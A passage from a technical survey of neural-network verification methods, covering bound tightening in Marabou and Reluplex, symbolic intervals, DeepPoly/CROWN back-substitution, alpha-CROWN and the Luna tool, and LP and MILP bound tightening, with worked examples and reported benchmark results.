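*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) introduced iterative propagation, an optional preprocessing step in Marabou that repeats short solver calls rather than the arithmetic rules. For each unfixed ReLU, the verifier temporarily assumes one phase and tries to solve the resulting query within a short time limit. If the answer is UNSAT, it fixes the ReLU in the other phase. It repeats this over the remaining unfixed ReLUs until a whole pass fixes none.

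This loop always ends, because every pass except the last fixes at least one ReLU and there are finitely many. It can still waste a lot of time. The default limit in the experiments was two seconds per ReLU, so one pass over 300 unfixed ReLUs can take up to ten minutes of computation, though the attempts can run in parallel.

To find out how much preprocessing was worthwhile, the same researchers varied the time limit per ReLU on 120 queries. Longer limits fixed more ReLUs and shortened the remaining search, but raising the limit beyond eight seconds no longer made the whole run faster.

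They also compared their best configuration with and without iterative propagation on 680 queries, with a one-hour limit for each. Iterative propagation raised the number solved from 566 to 574. Both configurations solved 45 satisfiable ACAS Xu queries, but iterative propagation increased the total time for these from 5,480 to 7,244 seconds. It slowed the solver down on easy queries and helped only on those that took more than about 500 seconds. The gain of eight queries is small, and the procedure calls the solver for each neuron. Rounds of simple arithmetic take far less computation, so they may stop being worthwhile at a quite different point.

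### What Reluplex and Marabou do

Reluplex tightens bounds throughout the simplex search. After every pivot, it uses the row that the pivot has just rewritten for the entering variable, because that row may imply a bound that no earlier row did. Once every few thousand pivots, it uses all the rows.

This schedule saves a lot of work. Without the auxiliary variables of later encodings, an ACAS Xu network needs 305 equations, one for each hidden neuron and each output. Tightening on all of them would mean examining 305 rows after every pivot. With a full pass every 3,000 pivots, the average is about 1.1 rows per pivot. Katz and colleagues note that a large network can require millions of pivots, so the total saving is large. However, a row that would fix a neuron may go unused for thousands of pivots, and the solver may split on that neuron in the meantime. Katz and colleagues chose the schedule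 heuristically and did not report results for other intervals between full passes.

Marabou 2.0 does more of this work before the search starts. Its preprocessor repeats the pass over all the constraints and removes any ReLU constraint whose phase becomes fixed. It then merges variables it has found to be equal and eliminates any that have become constant. In the running example with a threshold of 0.9, propagation leaves y2 = 0 and neuron 1 active. The preprocessor could then drop y2 and merge x, b1, y1 and z into one variable between 0.9 and 1.

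The 60-fold speed-up that Wu and colleagues report applies only to this propagation pass. It could greatly reduce the total running time of queries where the pass was the bottleneck, but it would hardly be noticeable for queries that spend hours in the search.

Marabou runs its network-level analysis whenever the search reaches a new state. The analysis starts from the latest bounds, including those from the last case split, and the solver uses the results immediately. According to Marabou's documentation, this analysis is DeepPoly by default, and the solver runs in a single thread. In an optional mode, Marabou preprocesses the query, runs the network-level analysis, and then passes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program to Gurobi, which does the search.

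Bounds that the solver deduces after a split hold only below that split. If the solver has assumed that neuron 1 is active and deduced y2 = 0, it must restore the old upper bound on y2 before it tries the inactive phase. Marabou 2.0 keeps bounds and phases in data structures that save their contents when the solver goes one level deeper and restore them when it backtracks. The solver therefore resumes from the bounds it had deduced at the parent state, without repeating the earlier rounds.

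## Symbolic bounds and back-substitution

Interval propagation gives only z ≤ 1.2 in the example network, because the intervals for y1 and y2 don't capture their dependence on the same input. Symbolic bounds preserve this dependence by giving each neuron two linear expressions, one that is never above its value and one that is never below it. The verifier computes numeric bounds from these expressions only when it needs them.

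### Symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) built this idea into a verifier named ReluVal. Its expressions are linear in the network's inputs. In the first hidden layer, both expressions for a neuron equal its pre-activation. In later layers, the upper expression for a weighted sum combines the upper expressions of neurons with positive weights and the lower expressions of neurons with negative weights. The lower expression does the reverse. The verifier computes numeric bounds by replacing each input with whichever of its bounds maximizes the upper expression or minimizes the lower one, a step called concretization.

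One published example is a network with two inputs, d in [4, 6] and e in [1, 5], and two hidden neurons with pre-activations 2d + 3e and d + e. The output is the first neuron minus the second. Interval propagation gives the hidden neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], and the output the range [0, 22]. Both neurons are always active, so the symbolic method can subtract their expressions directly to get d + 2e, which has the range [6, 16]. If the property requires an output of at most 20, only the symbolic bound proves it.

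This works because a fixed neuron passes its expressions on unchanged or sets both to 0. For an unfixed neuron, no single linear expression equals the output, so ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It also replaces the upper expression with the number u, unless that expression is positive for every allowed input. When both are replaced, the bounds in later layers no longer reflect how the neuron depends on the inputs.

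Both hidden neurons in the running example are unfixed, so ReluVal replaces its expressions for y1 and y2 with the intervals [0, 1] and [0, 0.2]. The resulting upper bound on z is 1.2, the same as with interval propagation. Wang and colleagues prove that ReluVal's bounds are never looser than those from interval propagation.

ReluVal compensates by bisecting the input range. Splitting the example's range at its midpoint, x = 0.4, is enough to answer the query. In the left half, y1 ≤ 0.4 and y2 ≤ 0.2, so z ≤ 0.6. In the right half, both neurons are fixed and z = x ≤ 1. In the ReluVal evaluation, symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. ReluVal was also about 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but that figure includes the effects of bisection, parallel threads and several other optimizations.

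Bisection becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows, so the same group looked for a better treatment of unfixed neurons. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents their next verifier, Neurify, which encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), one through the origin and one through the point (l, 0). The upper line exceeds the true output by at most −lu/(u − l), whereas the constant u can exceed it by u. For neuron 1 in the example, the largest error drops from 1 to about 0.17. Because the lines are linear in b, the verifier can keep an expression in the inputs through to the output. Wang, Pei and colleagues report that this cuts the overestimation by 59.64% on average compared with ReluVal's method.

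### Working backward through the layers

ReluVal and Neurify carry expressions forward from the inputs. With back-substitution, a verifier instead writes a neuron's bound in terms of the previous layer, then rewrites that in terms of the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* and describe back-substitution as giving tighter bounds but requiring more computation.

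Back-substitution gives tighter bounds than a forward method because terms can cancel before the verifier approximates anything. Suppose y1 from the example feeds two neurons with pre-activations y1 + 2 and y1 + 1, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 1. Back-substitution finds this exact value because y1 cancels in the first step. A forward method has already replaced y1 with two different lines. If these lines are (x + 0.2)/1.2 above and x below, subtracting the second neuron's lower expression from the first neuron's upper expression gives an upper bound of 1.2, and the lower bound is 0.8.

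Two groups published nearly the same back-substitution method within a few months. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. For ReLU networks, the two are usually treated as one analysis. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) ranks DeepPoly among the most widely used analyses of its kind.

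For each unfixed neuron, the method uses one line above the ReLU and one below it:

- y ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)
- y ≥ αb, with α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is valid for any α in that range, because αb is at most b when b is positive and at most 0 when b is negative. The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ b, which correspond to α = 0 and α = 1. Singh and colleagues allow only one at a time. Keeping both would give every neuron two possible replacements, and the number of constraints could grow rapidly from layer to layer.

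To find an upper bound on a pre-activation or an output, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the post-activations y_j in the previous layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unfixed y_j with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. Replace active neurons with b_j and inactive ones with 0.
3. Replace each b_j with its own weighted sum over the layer before, and add up the coefficients of each variable.
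4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain.
5. Concretize, using the upper bound of each input with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each input with a negative one.

For a lower bound, the choices in steps 2 and 5 are reversed. The sign rule in step 2 keeps the result valid. An upper bound on y1 − y2, for example, requires replacing y2 with a lower bound, because a smaller y2 makes the difference larger.

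The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier has to process the hidden layers in order. It bounds every neuron in a layer by substituting all the way back to the inputs, computes the lines for that layer, and moves on to the next.

In the example, the first layer has b1 in [−0.2, 1] and b2 in [−1, 0.2]. Both coefficients in z = y1 + y2 are positive, so the verifier uses both upper lines:

- y1 ≤ (b1 + 0.2)/1.2 = (x + 0.2)/1.2
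- y2 ≤ 0.2(b2 + 1)/1.2 = (0.2 − 0.2x)/1.2

Their sum is z ≤ (0.8x + 0.4)/1.2. The coefficient of x is positive, so the maximum is at x = 1, where the expression equals 1. This contradicts the output constraint z ≥ 1.1, so the query is UNSAT after a single pass with no case split. The pass uses the output constraint only in the final comparison. The bound is exact. If the network had another neuron with pre-activation z − 1.1, interval propagation would leave its phase unfixed, but the new bound would prove it inactive.

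Back-substitution does not always give exact bounds. Singh and colleagues use a network with two inputs, s and t, between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations s + t and s − t. The sum of the two neurons' outputs never exceeds 2, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4. Each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, so the upper lines are 0.5(s + t) + 1 and 0.5(s − t) + 1. Their sum is s + 2, which is at most 3. The error comes from adding two relaxations that cannot both be at their worst for the same input. Some later methods correct this by treating several ReLUs together.

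Back-substitution also uses a single line for each neuron, chosen in advance. *ConstraintFlow* (2024), which introduces a language for writing such analyses, describes back-substitution as approximately solving a linear program over the same constraints. Solving that program exactly can give tighter bounds but takes longer.

### Choosing the lower slope

DeepPoly and CROWN choose α for each neuron to minimize the area between the two lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so they use α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 if it is smaller. With l = −1 and u = 4, the areas are 10 and 2.5, so α = 1.

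Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that, like Neurify, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. They measured the largest perturbation of an image for which each method could prove that the classifier would not switch from its predicted class to a chosen wrong one. The area rule raised this figure by 19% to 26% on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, with up to 1,024 neurons per layer, and a seven-layer network for small photographs. It took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

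However, the rule sets each neuron's slope separately, and the slopes that are best individually may give a loose bound together. In the example, neuron 1 has u = 1 and l = −0.2, so it gets α1 = 1 and y1 ≥ x. Neuron 2 has u = 0.2 and l = −1, so it gets α2 = 0 and y2 ≥ 0. The lower bound is then z ≥ x ≥ −0.2, which is worse than the 0 from interval propagation. In general, the two lower lines give z ≥ (α1 − α2)x, and the best bound, 0, requires equal slopes.

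| Method | Lower bound on z | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0 | 1.2 |
| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | 0 | 1.2 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin, Neurify) | −0.133 | 1 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN with the area rule | −0.2 | 1 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN with α1 = α2 | 0 | 1 |

DeepPoly on its own gives y1 a lower bound of −0.2, although a ReLU output can't be negative. Singh and colleagues do this deliberately, because their method requires the numerical bounds to contain everything that the two lines allow. A solver that already has the interval bounds keeps the tighter bound on each side, which gives [0, 1] for z.

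α-CROWN, which dates from 2021, treats the slopes as parameters to optimize. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how it works. It starts from the slopes that the area rule gives, runs a full back-substitution, and computes how the resulting bound would change with each α. It then moves every α a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, puts any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back at the nearest end, and repeats. Any slopes in that range give a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any time.

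The lower bound on z is −0.2(α1 − α2), and the slopes start at α1 = 1 and α2 = 0. With a constant step size of 0.5, each step lowers α1 by 0.1 and raises α2 by 0.1. The bound is −0.16 after one step. After five steps, both slopes are 0.5 and the bound is 0.

The best slopes depend on the quantity being bounded. In the example, the upper bound on y1 − y2 is 1 + α2, which is tightest at α2 = 0, whereas the lower bound on z with α1 = 1 is tightest at α2 = 1. LeCates and Wu therefore optimize the lower and upper bounds separately and use different slopes for each layer where a substitution starts. α-CROWN underlies α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2024 and 2025.

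### The cost per neuron and per network

Substituting through one layer of n neurons takes n² multiplications, because it multiplies a row of n coefficients by an n-by-n weight matrix. Each bound for a neuron in layer k therefore takes about kn² multiplications, and a whole layer takes about kn³. Over m layers, the total is on the order of m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues report. Doubling a network's width therefore increases the number of multiplications about eightfold, and doubling its depth increases it about fourfold.

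For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, computing one bound for a neuron in the last hidden layer takes 4 · 2,500 + 250 = 10,250 multiplications, compared with 50 for the row rule. Computing both bounds for every hidden neuron after the first layer and for the five outputs takes about 2.75 million multiplications. This is roughly 100 times as many as interval propagation takes, but a modern processor can still do them in milliseconds.

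The computation required for back-substitution grows quickly in image networks because it has to start from every layer, including convolutional layers with orders of magnitude more neurons than the output. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) contrasts this with backpropagation, which computes gradients during training and usually starts only from the last layer, typically a small one.

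Verifiers can avoid much of this work. A first pass with interval bounds finds neurons whose ReLUs are already fixed. These ReLUs are exactly linear, so verifiers don't need to tighten their bounds by substitution. A variant called CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for all the hidden neurons and substitutes backward only from the outputs. On an ACAS Xu network, this would take about 154,000 multiplications instead of 2.75 million, but the lines bounding the ReLUs would be looser in deep layers, where interval bounds are loosest.

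### How Marabou connects it to the simplex search

Back-substitution requires each variable to be assigned to a layer. A simplex-based solver has only a list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, and users can build such a list by hand without supplying a network file. Marabou therefore reconstructs the layers from the constraints.

In the running example, such a reconstruction can start from the input x, which is known. The equations b1 = x and b2 = −x each contain exactly one variable not yet assigned to a layer, so they define a layer of weighted sums. The two ReLU constraints then determine the layer of y1 and y2, and the equation z = y1 + y2 determines the layer of the output.

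Wu and colleagues store the result as a graph of layers in a component called the network-level reasoner. Each layer holds its weights, the layers that feed it, and a map from its neurons to the solver's variables. The solver needs this map because preprocessing can renumber the variables. If the constraints do not form a recognizable network, Marabou does not create the reasoner and relies on its other deductions. Marabou can also reconstruct networks in which some connections skip layers. It did so for Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs, from constraints that the researchers wrote by hand.

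The reasoner uses the solver's current bounds on each b to determine the lines, and its current bounds on the inputs to compute the final numeric bounds. For instance, if the solver has assumed that neuron 1 is active, then l = 0 and the two lines for y1 merge into y1 = b1. The row b1 = x also raises the lower bound of x to 0, so the expression z ≥ x now gives z ≥ 0 instead of z ≥ −0.2.

The reasoner returns numeric bounds, which the simplex engine can use like any others. In the example, it returns z ≤ 1 at the root. The query requires z ≥ 1.1, so Marabou can return UNSAT before making any simplex pivots.

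Plain back-substitution does not use the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. If the query requires z ≥ 0.9, the pass gives z ≤ 1 but leaves x and both hidden neurons with their original ranges, even though z ≤ (0.8x + 0.4)/1.2 then implies x ≥ 0.85. The row rules do carry the output constraint backward, and in this example they fix both neurons.

Back-substitution also makes only partial use of assumptions from case splits. Consider two inputs s and t between −1 and 1, and two neurons with pre-activations s + t and s + t + 3. Suppose the solver assumes that the first neuron is inactive, so s + t ≤ 0 and the second pre-activation can be at most 3. Back-substitution still gives an upper bound of 5, because it sets both inputs to 1 even though that violates the assumption. Tightening bounds with the original equations also gives 5, since each input can still reach 1 on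 its own. But a pivot can produce a row in which the second pre-activation equals the first plus 3, which gives the correct bound. Kouvaros and colleagues mention complete verifiers that include split constraints in the propagation through Lagrangian relaxation, which adds constraints to an expression with adjustable weights. Because plain back-substitution chooses each input's value separately, it also ignores any linear constraint between inputs that the user includes in the query.

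Back-substitution can similarly lose bounds learned in the middle of the network. Suppose the solver has deduced z ≤ 0.7, and z feeds a neuron with pre-activation z − 0.8. Back-substitution replaces z with its expression in x and gets an upper bound of 0.2, which leaves the neuron unfixed. The row rule uses 0.7 directly and gets −0.1, which fixes it. Marabou runs both kinds of deduction on the same variables and keeps the tighter bound, in this case −0.1.

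### Skipping neurons whose phase is already clear

The search repeats the analysis at every state, so a faster back-substitution can save time thousands of times. The method of Kouvaros and colleagues stops substituting for a neuron once a partial result proves which phase the neuron is in.

A quick forward pass first gives every layer expressions in terms of the inputs. When the verifier is bounding the neurons of layer i and has substituted back as far as layer j, it can insert the forward expressions for layer j and jump directly to the inputs. The resulting bounds are usually looser than those from a complete substitution, but if they show that a neuron's pre-activation cannot be negative, the neuron is active, and the verifier drops its row from the matrix it carries back through the remaining layers. The bounding lines for the unfixed neurons stay the same, so the output bounds lose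 no precision.

The jump takes about s_i · s_j · s_0 multiplications, where s_i and s_j are the sizes of the two layers and s_0 is the number of inputs, so it is useful mainly for queries with few inputs. To decide whether to jump, the verifier first inserts the known numerical bounds of layer j and counts how many neurons these bounds would already fix. It jumps only if the expected savings exceed the computation the jump requires.

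Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on image networks under small brightness changes or bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image. The times below are totals for single bounding passes, without a search.

| Network | Perturbation size | Standard (s) | With skipping (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10⁻² | 34,374 | 33,572 | −2% |
| ResNet18 | 10⁻⁴ | 16,056 | 9,976 | −38% |
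| ResNet34 | 10⁻⁴ | 52,851 | 40,243 | −24% |
| TinyYOLO | 10⁻⁴ | 3,016 | 1,470 | −51% |
| CIFAR bias field | 10⁻² | 1,114 | 1,316 | +18% |

The gains disappear when perturbations are large or very small. Large perturbations leave too many neurons unfixed for the shortcut to help. With very small ones, the forward pass on the smaller networks has probably fixed most neurons already. Without the rule for deciding when to jump, the saving on ResNet18 at 10⁻⁴ fell from 38% to 9%, and ResNet34 gained nothing.

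Adding the method to Venus, a complete verifier that searches with case splits, cut the total time on ResNet18 from 9,243 to 6,915 seconds at a perturbation size of 10⁻⁵, excluding five queries that ran out of memory. On the bias-field network, the best saving was 16.5%. The tests did not include Marabou. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, which favors the method, but its 300 neurons make it far smaller than any network in these tests, so the saving there would probably be small.

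### Luna

Until recently, all practical implementations of α-CROWN were in Python, while Marabou is written in C++. Luna, which LeCates and Wu introduced in 2026, implements interval propagation, DeepPoly/CROWN and α-CROWN in C++. Haoze Wu is also the first author of the Marabou 2.0 paper, but Luna is a separate program, and Marabou has its own DeepPoly analysis. Verifiers such as Marabou can link to Luna directly, and LeCates and Wu describe its integration into a complete verifier as ongoing work.

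Optimizing slopes for the output alone may improve the output bound but loosen the bounds of some hidden neurons. This can leave more neurons unfixed and loosen other bounds. Luna therefore keeps the best bounds found so far for each hidden neuron and never uses looser ones in a later iteration.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025. Both tools ran 20 iterations of slope optimization, with 40 processor cores and a limit of 300 seconds per instance. Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of the 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA for 1,887, including instances where the bounds did not settle the property. Luna was faster on average on all 11 sets. Its bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and looser by at most 0.22% on two.

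| Benchmark set | Average width, Luna | Average width, auto_LiRPA | Time, Luna (s) | Time, auto_LiRPA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 867.42 | 882.90 | 1.41 | 6.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 44.88 | 136.59 |
| LinearizeNN | 43.44 | 48.53 | 2.96 | 6.59 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 207.98 | 213.18 | 18.63 | 45.03 |

On small networks, Luna's speed-up comes mostly from starting faster. In a separate test with tiny networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds in total and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. Subtracting these figures from the ACAS Xu times leaves roughly 0.9 seconds for Luna and 1.4 for auto_LiRPA. With a graphics processor, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. But on ACAS Xu, using the graphics processor raised Luna's average time from 1.41 to 3.94 seconds.

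These times are for bounding a network once. A complete verifier would incur the start-up time only once but would repeat the bounding at each search state. With 20 iterations for the lower bounds and 20 for the upper ones, α-CROWN performs about 40 times as many back-substitution passes as plain DeepPoly and also computes gradients. At 0.9 seconds per state, bounding 1,000 search states would take 15 minutes. A solver might therefore run α-CROWN only at the root or with fewer iterations, and use plain DeepPoly elsewhere. LeCates and Wu did not measure how many case splits the tighter bounds would save.

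## Solving a linear or mixed-integer program for each neuron

Back-substitution replaces each unfixed ReLU with one line and adds up the results. A verifier can instead give all the constraints to an optimization solver, which computes the largest and smallest values a neuron can take. Replacing each ReLU with its triangle relaxation makes this a linear program (LP). Encoding each ReLU exactly makes it a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which gives exact bounds but can take exponential time. General-purpose solvers use the same idea outside neural networks, where it is called optimization-based bound tightening.

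### The linear program

To find an upper bound on the pre-activation b_i of a neuron in layer k, the verifier maximizes b_i subject to these constraints:

- the bounds on the inputs
- the equation that defines b_i, and those that define every b_j in the earlier layers
- y_j = b_j for each active neuron in the earlier layers, and y_j = 0 for each inactive one
- y_j ≥ 0, y_j ≥ b_j and y_j ≤ u_j(b_j − l_j)/(u_j − l_j) for each unfixed neuron in the earlier layers
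- any other linear constraints known to hold, such as those from case splits

Minimizing b_i under the same constraints gives the lower bound, so each neuron needs two LPs. The triangles for a layer depend on that layer's l and u, so the verifier has to finish one layer before it starts the next. It can skip the first hidden layer if the inputs have independent intervals, because interval propagation is already exact there. It can also skip any neuron that a faster method has fixed.

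In the running example, the LPs for the output maximize and minimize y1 + y2 over x in [−0.2, 1]. The upper sides of the two triangles give a maximum of 1, at x = 1, as back-substitution did. The minimum is 0, because the LP includes all four lower constraints, y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x, y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ −x. Back-substitution could use only one lower line per neuron, and the usual rule for choosing it gave −0.2.

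The LP also uses information that back-substitution loses. In the previous section's example with pre-activations s + t and s + t + 3, an LP that includes the split constraint s + t ≤ 0 gives the second neuron its correct upper bound of 3, whereas back-substitution gave 5.

### Why the LP is never looser than back-substitution

Both lines that back-substitution uses follow from the triangle's constraints. The upper line is one of the triangle's sides, and the lower line y ≥ αb is the sum of α times the constraint y ≥ b and 1 − α times the constraint y ≥ 0. A bound from back-substitution is therefore a weighted sum of the LP's constraints, so every point that satisfies those constraints also satisfies the bound. If both methods start from the same l and u, the LP's maximum can't be higher than the upper bound from back-substitution.

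By LP duality, the best bound obtainable from any such weighted sum equals the LP's optimum. Back-substitution picks one set of weights by a simple rule, while an LP solver finds the best set. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes back-substitution as a greedy way to solve the LP.

Salman and colleagues also show that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the bounds on its pre-activation, can give a tighter result than the LP from the same bounds. They prove that the same limit applies to methods that start from the exact ReLU constraints and bound the result with adjustable weights.

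### Where the LP stops being exact

The previous section's network with two inputs s and t between −1 and 1 shows the limit. Its output is

max(0, s + t) + max(0, s − t)

and its true maximum is 2, but back-substitution gives 3. Call the two pre-activations b7 = s + t and b8 = s − t.

The LP's maximum is also 3, so solving it exactly does not improve the bound here. At s = 1 and t = 0, both pre-activations are 1, and since each ranges from −2 to 2, the triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, although the true outputs are 1. If the sum fed a neuron with pre-activation y7 + y8 − 2.5, the LP would give an upper bound of 0.5 and leave the neuron unfixed, even though it is always inactive.

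A single ReLU can have a tighter relaxation than the triangle if the relaxation also uses the bounds on the neuron's individual inputs. Since s ≤ 1, max(0, s + t) is at most 1 + t, and max(0, s − t) is at most 1 − t. Adding these two inequalities gives the exact maximum, 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such constraints and uses them to overcome the limit that Salman and colleagues describe, but they make the relaxation more complicated.

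To measure how much the LP gains, Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving LPs for image classifiers. One measure was robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. A verifier gives an upper bound on this share by counting every image it can't prove safe. The table shows the results for a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The last column is a lower bound, which counts the images for which the MILP solver found an allowed perturbation that causes a misclassification.

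| Training | Perturbation per pixel | Back-substitution | LP for every neuron | MILP | Proven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% | 10.16% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 11.38% | 6.11% |
| To suit LP-based verification | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% |

The LPs closed between 28% and 45% of the gap between back-substitution and the MILP figure. Salman and colleagues consider this a minor improvement for so much computation, and conclude that better LP-based methods alone won't make verification tight. The MILP runs were limited to an hour per image, so the last two columns differ for the first two networks.

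A second experiment by the same researchers shows how much the bounds on hidden neurons matter. It measured the largest perturbation that each method could prove safe for ten test images. On a normally trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, back-substitution reached an average of 0.0126. Solving an LP only for the output raised this to 0.0133, a gain no larger than the tolerance of the search. Also solving LPs for all the hidden neurons raised it to 0.0168. An attack found misclassifications at about 0.046, so a large gap remained.

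### The mixed-integer encoding

A MILP removes the error by encoding each ReLU exactly. It adds a variable δ for each unfixed neuron, which must be 0 or 1 and records the neuron's phase:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ b
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ b − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third constraint forces y to 0, and the second then requires b ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ b − l, which holds for every b in the allowed range. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ b, so y = b, and the first requires b ≥ 0. The third is then just y ≤ u.

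Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that this encoding is correct, and build a verifier on it. They note that the encoding reduces to the triangle relaxation if δ can take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint requires δ ≥ y/u. Since l is negative, the fourth is least restrictive when δ is as small as possible. Substituting δ = y/u into the fourth constraint gives y ≤ b − l + ly/u, which rearranges to y ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

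A MILP solver starts from this relaxation. For y7 + y8, it first finds the LP's maximum of 3, with both δ variables at 0.75. Since neither is 0 or 1, it branches, say on neuron 7:

1. With neuron 7 inactive, y7 = 0 and s + t ≤ 0. The relaxed maximum is 2, at s = 1 and t = −1. There the relaxed y8 equals the true output, so 2 is attainable.
2. With neuron 7 active, y7 = s + t. The relaxed maximum is still 3, so the solver branches again on neuron 8.
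3. With neuron 8 inactive, the sum is s + t, which is at most 2. With neuron 8 active, the sum is 2s, which is also at most 2.

The solver has therefore proved with three leaves that the maximum is 2. This procedure is similar to the verifier's search through ReLU phases, but it runs separately for each bound.

### Loose bounds weaken the program

In the encoding, u and −l serve as big-M constants, which are numbers large enough to switch a constraint off when it shouldn't apply. Any valid bounds work, so loose bounds never make the MILP's final answer wrong, but they weaken the relaxation and lengthen the search.

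Suppose the only known bounds on b7 and b8 were −20 and 20. Each triangle would then allow y ≤ 0.5b + 10, and the LP's maximum would be 21 instead of 3. The MILP would still return 2, but the relaxed maximum with neuron 7 inactive would be 11 instead of 2, so the solver would have to branch there too and visit all four combinations of phases.

A program meant to tighten bounds works poorly if it starts from loose bounds. Going through the network layer by layer helps, because each program can use the tightened bounds from all earlier layers.

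*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) measured the effect on 1,080 trained networks. Replacing interval bounds with LP bounds reduced the time for solving the MILPs by a geometric average of 43%, counting only problems solved with both sets of bounds. It did not greatly increase the number of problems solved within the time limit.

### Using cheap methods first

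An ACAS Xu network has 250 hidden neurons after the first layer and five outputs, so bounding all of them takes up to 510 LPs. The number of LPs quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. In an example from Salman and colleagues, a network with 10,000 neurons requires about 100,000 LPs for ten test images. At ten seconds each, these would take about 11 days on one machine. Each LP also takes longer to solve in later layers, because the program for a layer includes all the layers before it.

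Tjeng and colleagues save much of this work by trying cheap methods first and using an expensive one only where it might change the encoding. For each neuron, their verifier does the following:

1. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method. If it is at most 0, the neuron is inactive, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound with the same method. If it is at least 0, the neuron is active, so stop.
3. If the neuron is still unfixed, repeat both steps with the next method, keeping the best bounds so far.

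For a neuron with pre-activation z − 1.1 in the running example, interval propagation gives [−1.1, 0.1], which doesn't determine the phase. The first LP then gives an upper bound of −0.1, so the neuron is inactive and the verifier can skip the second LP. Skipping it doesn't weaken the encoding, because y = 0 is exact whatever the lower bound on b is.

Tjeng and colleagues tested a verifier that used interval propagation followed by LPs. They also describe solving a MILP for each neuron as a possible third stage, but left it out of the main experiments because it can be slow for deep layers.

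In their ablation test, they removed one feature at a time and checked the robustness of a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The times are averages per image.

| Version | Time for bounds (s) | Time for final MILP (s) | Average search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| LPs without interval propagation first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
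| Bounds that hold for every possible image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Same constant for −l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 3% |

Starting with interval propagation halved the time for computing bounds and barely changed the search. The other two features had much larger effects. In the third row, the verifier computed bounds once for all valid images and reused them. Computing them took 3,593 seconds, which the table does not include. These bounds were much looser than bounds for small perturbations of one image, and the final MILP took about 700 times as long.

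In the last row, the encoding used the larger of −l and u in place of both. For neuron 1 in the running example, with l = −0.2 and u = 1, it would treat the lower bound as −1, and the relaxation would allow y1 to reach 0.5 at b1 = 0, instead of 0.17. The time to compute bounds rose more than a thousandfold, probably because the LPs for those bounds use the same encoding, so the extra looseness carries over from layer to layer.

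Verification time seems to depend more on the number of unfixed neurons than on the size of the network. The full method left an average of only 121 of the 4,804 neurons unfixed, and verification took an average of 3.5 seconds. Another network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unfixed neurons and took an average of 136 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were unfixed, in an average of 15 seconds per image. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that changes a classification, though they took the times for Reluplex from an earlier paper.

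### Stopping a program early

A verifier often doesn't need the exact optimum. While a MILP solver maximizes b, it maintains a proven upper bound that falls as the search continues. Once this bound reaches 0, the neuron must be inactive and the solver can stop. When minimizing b, the solver can stop once the proven lower bound reaches 0, because the neuron must then be active.

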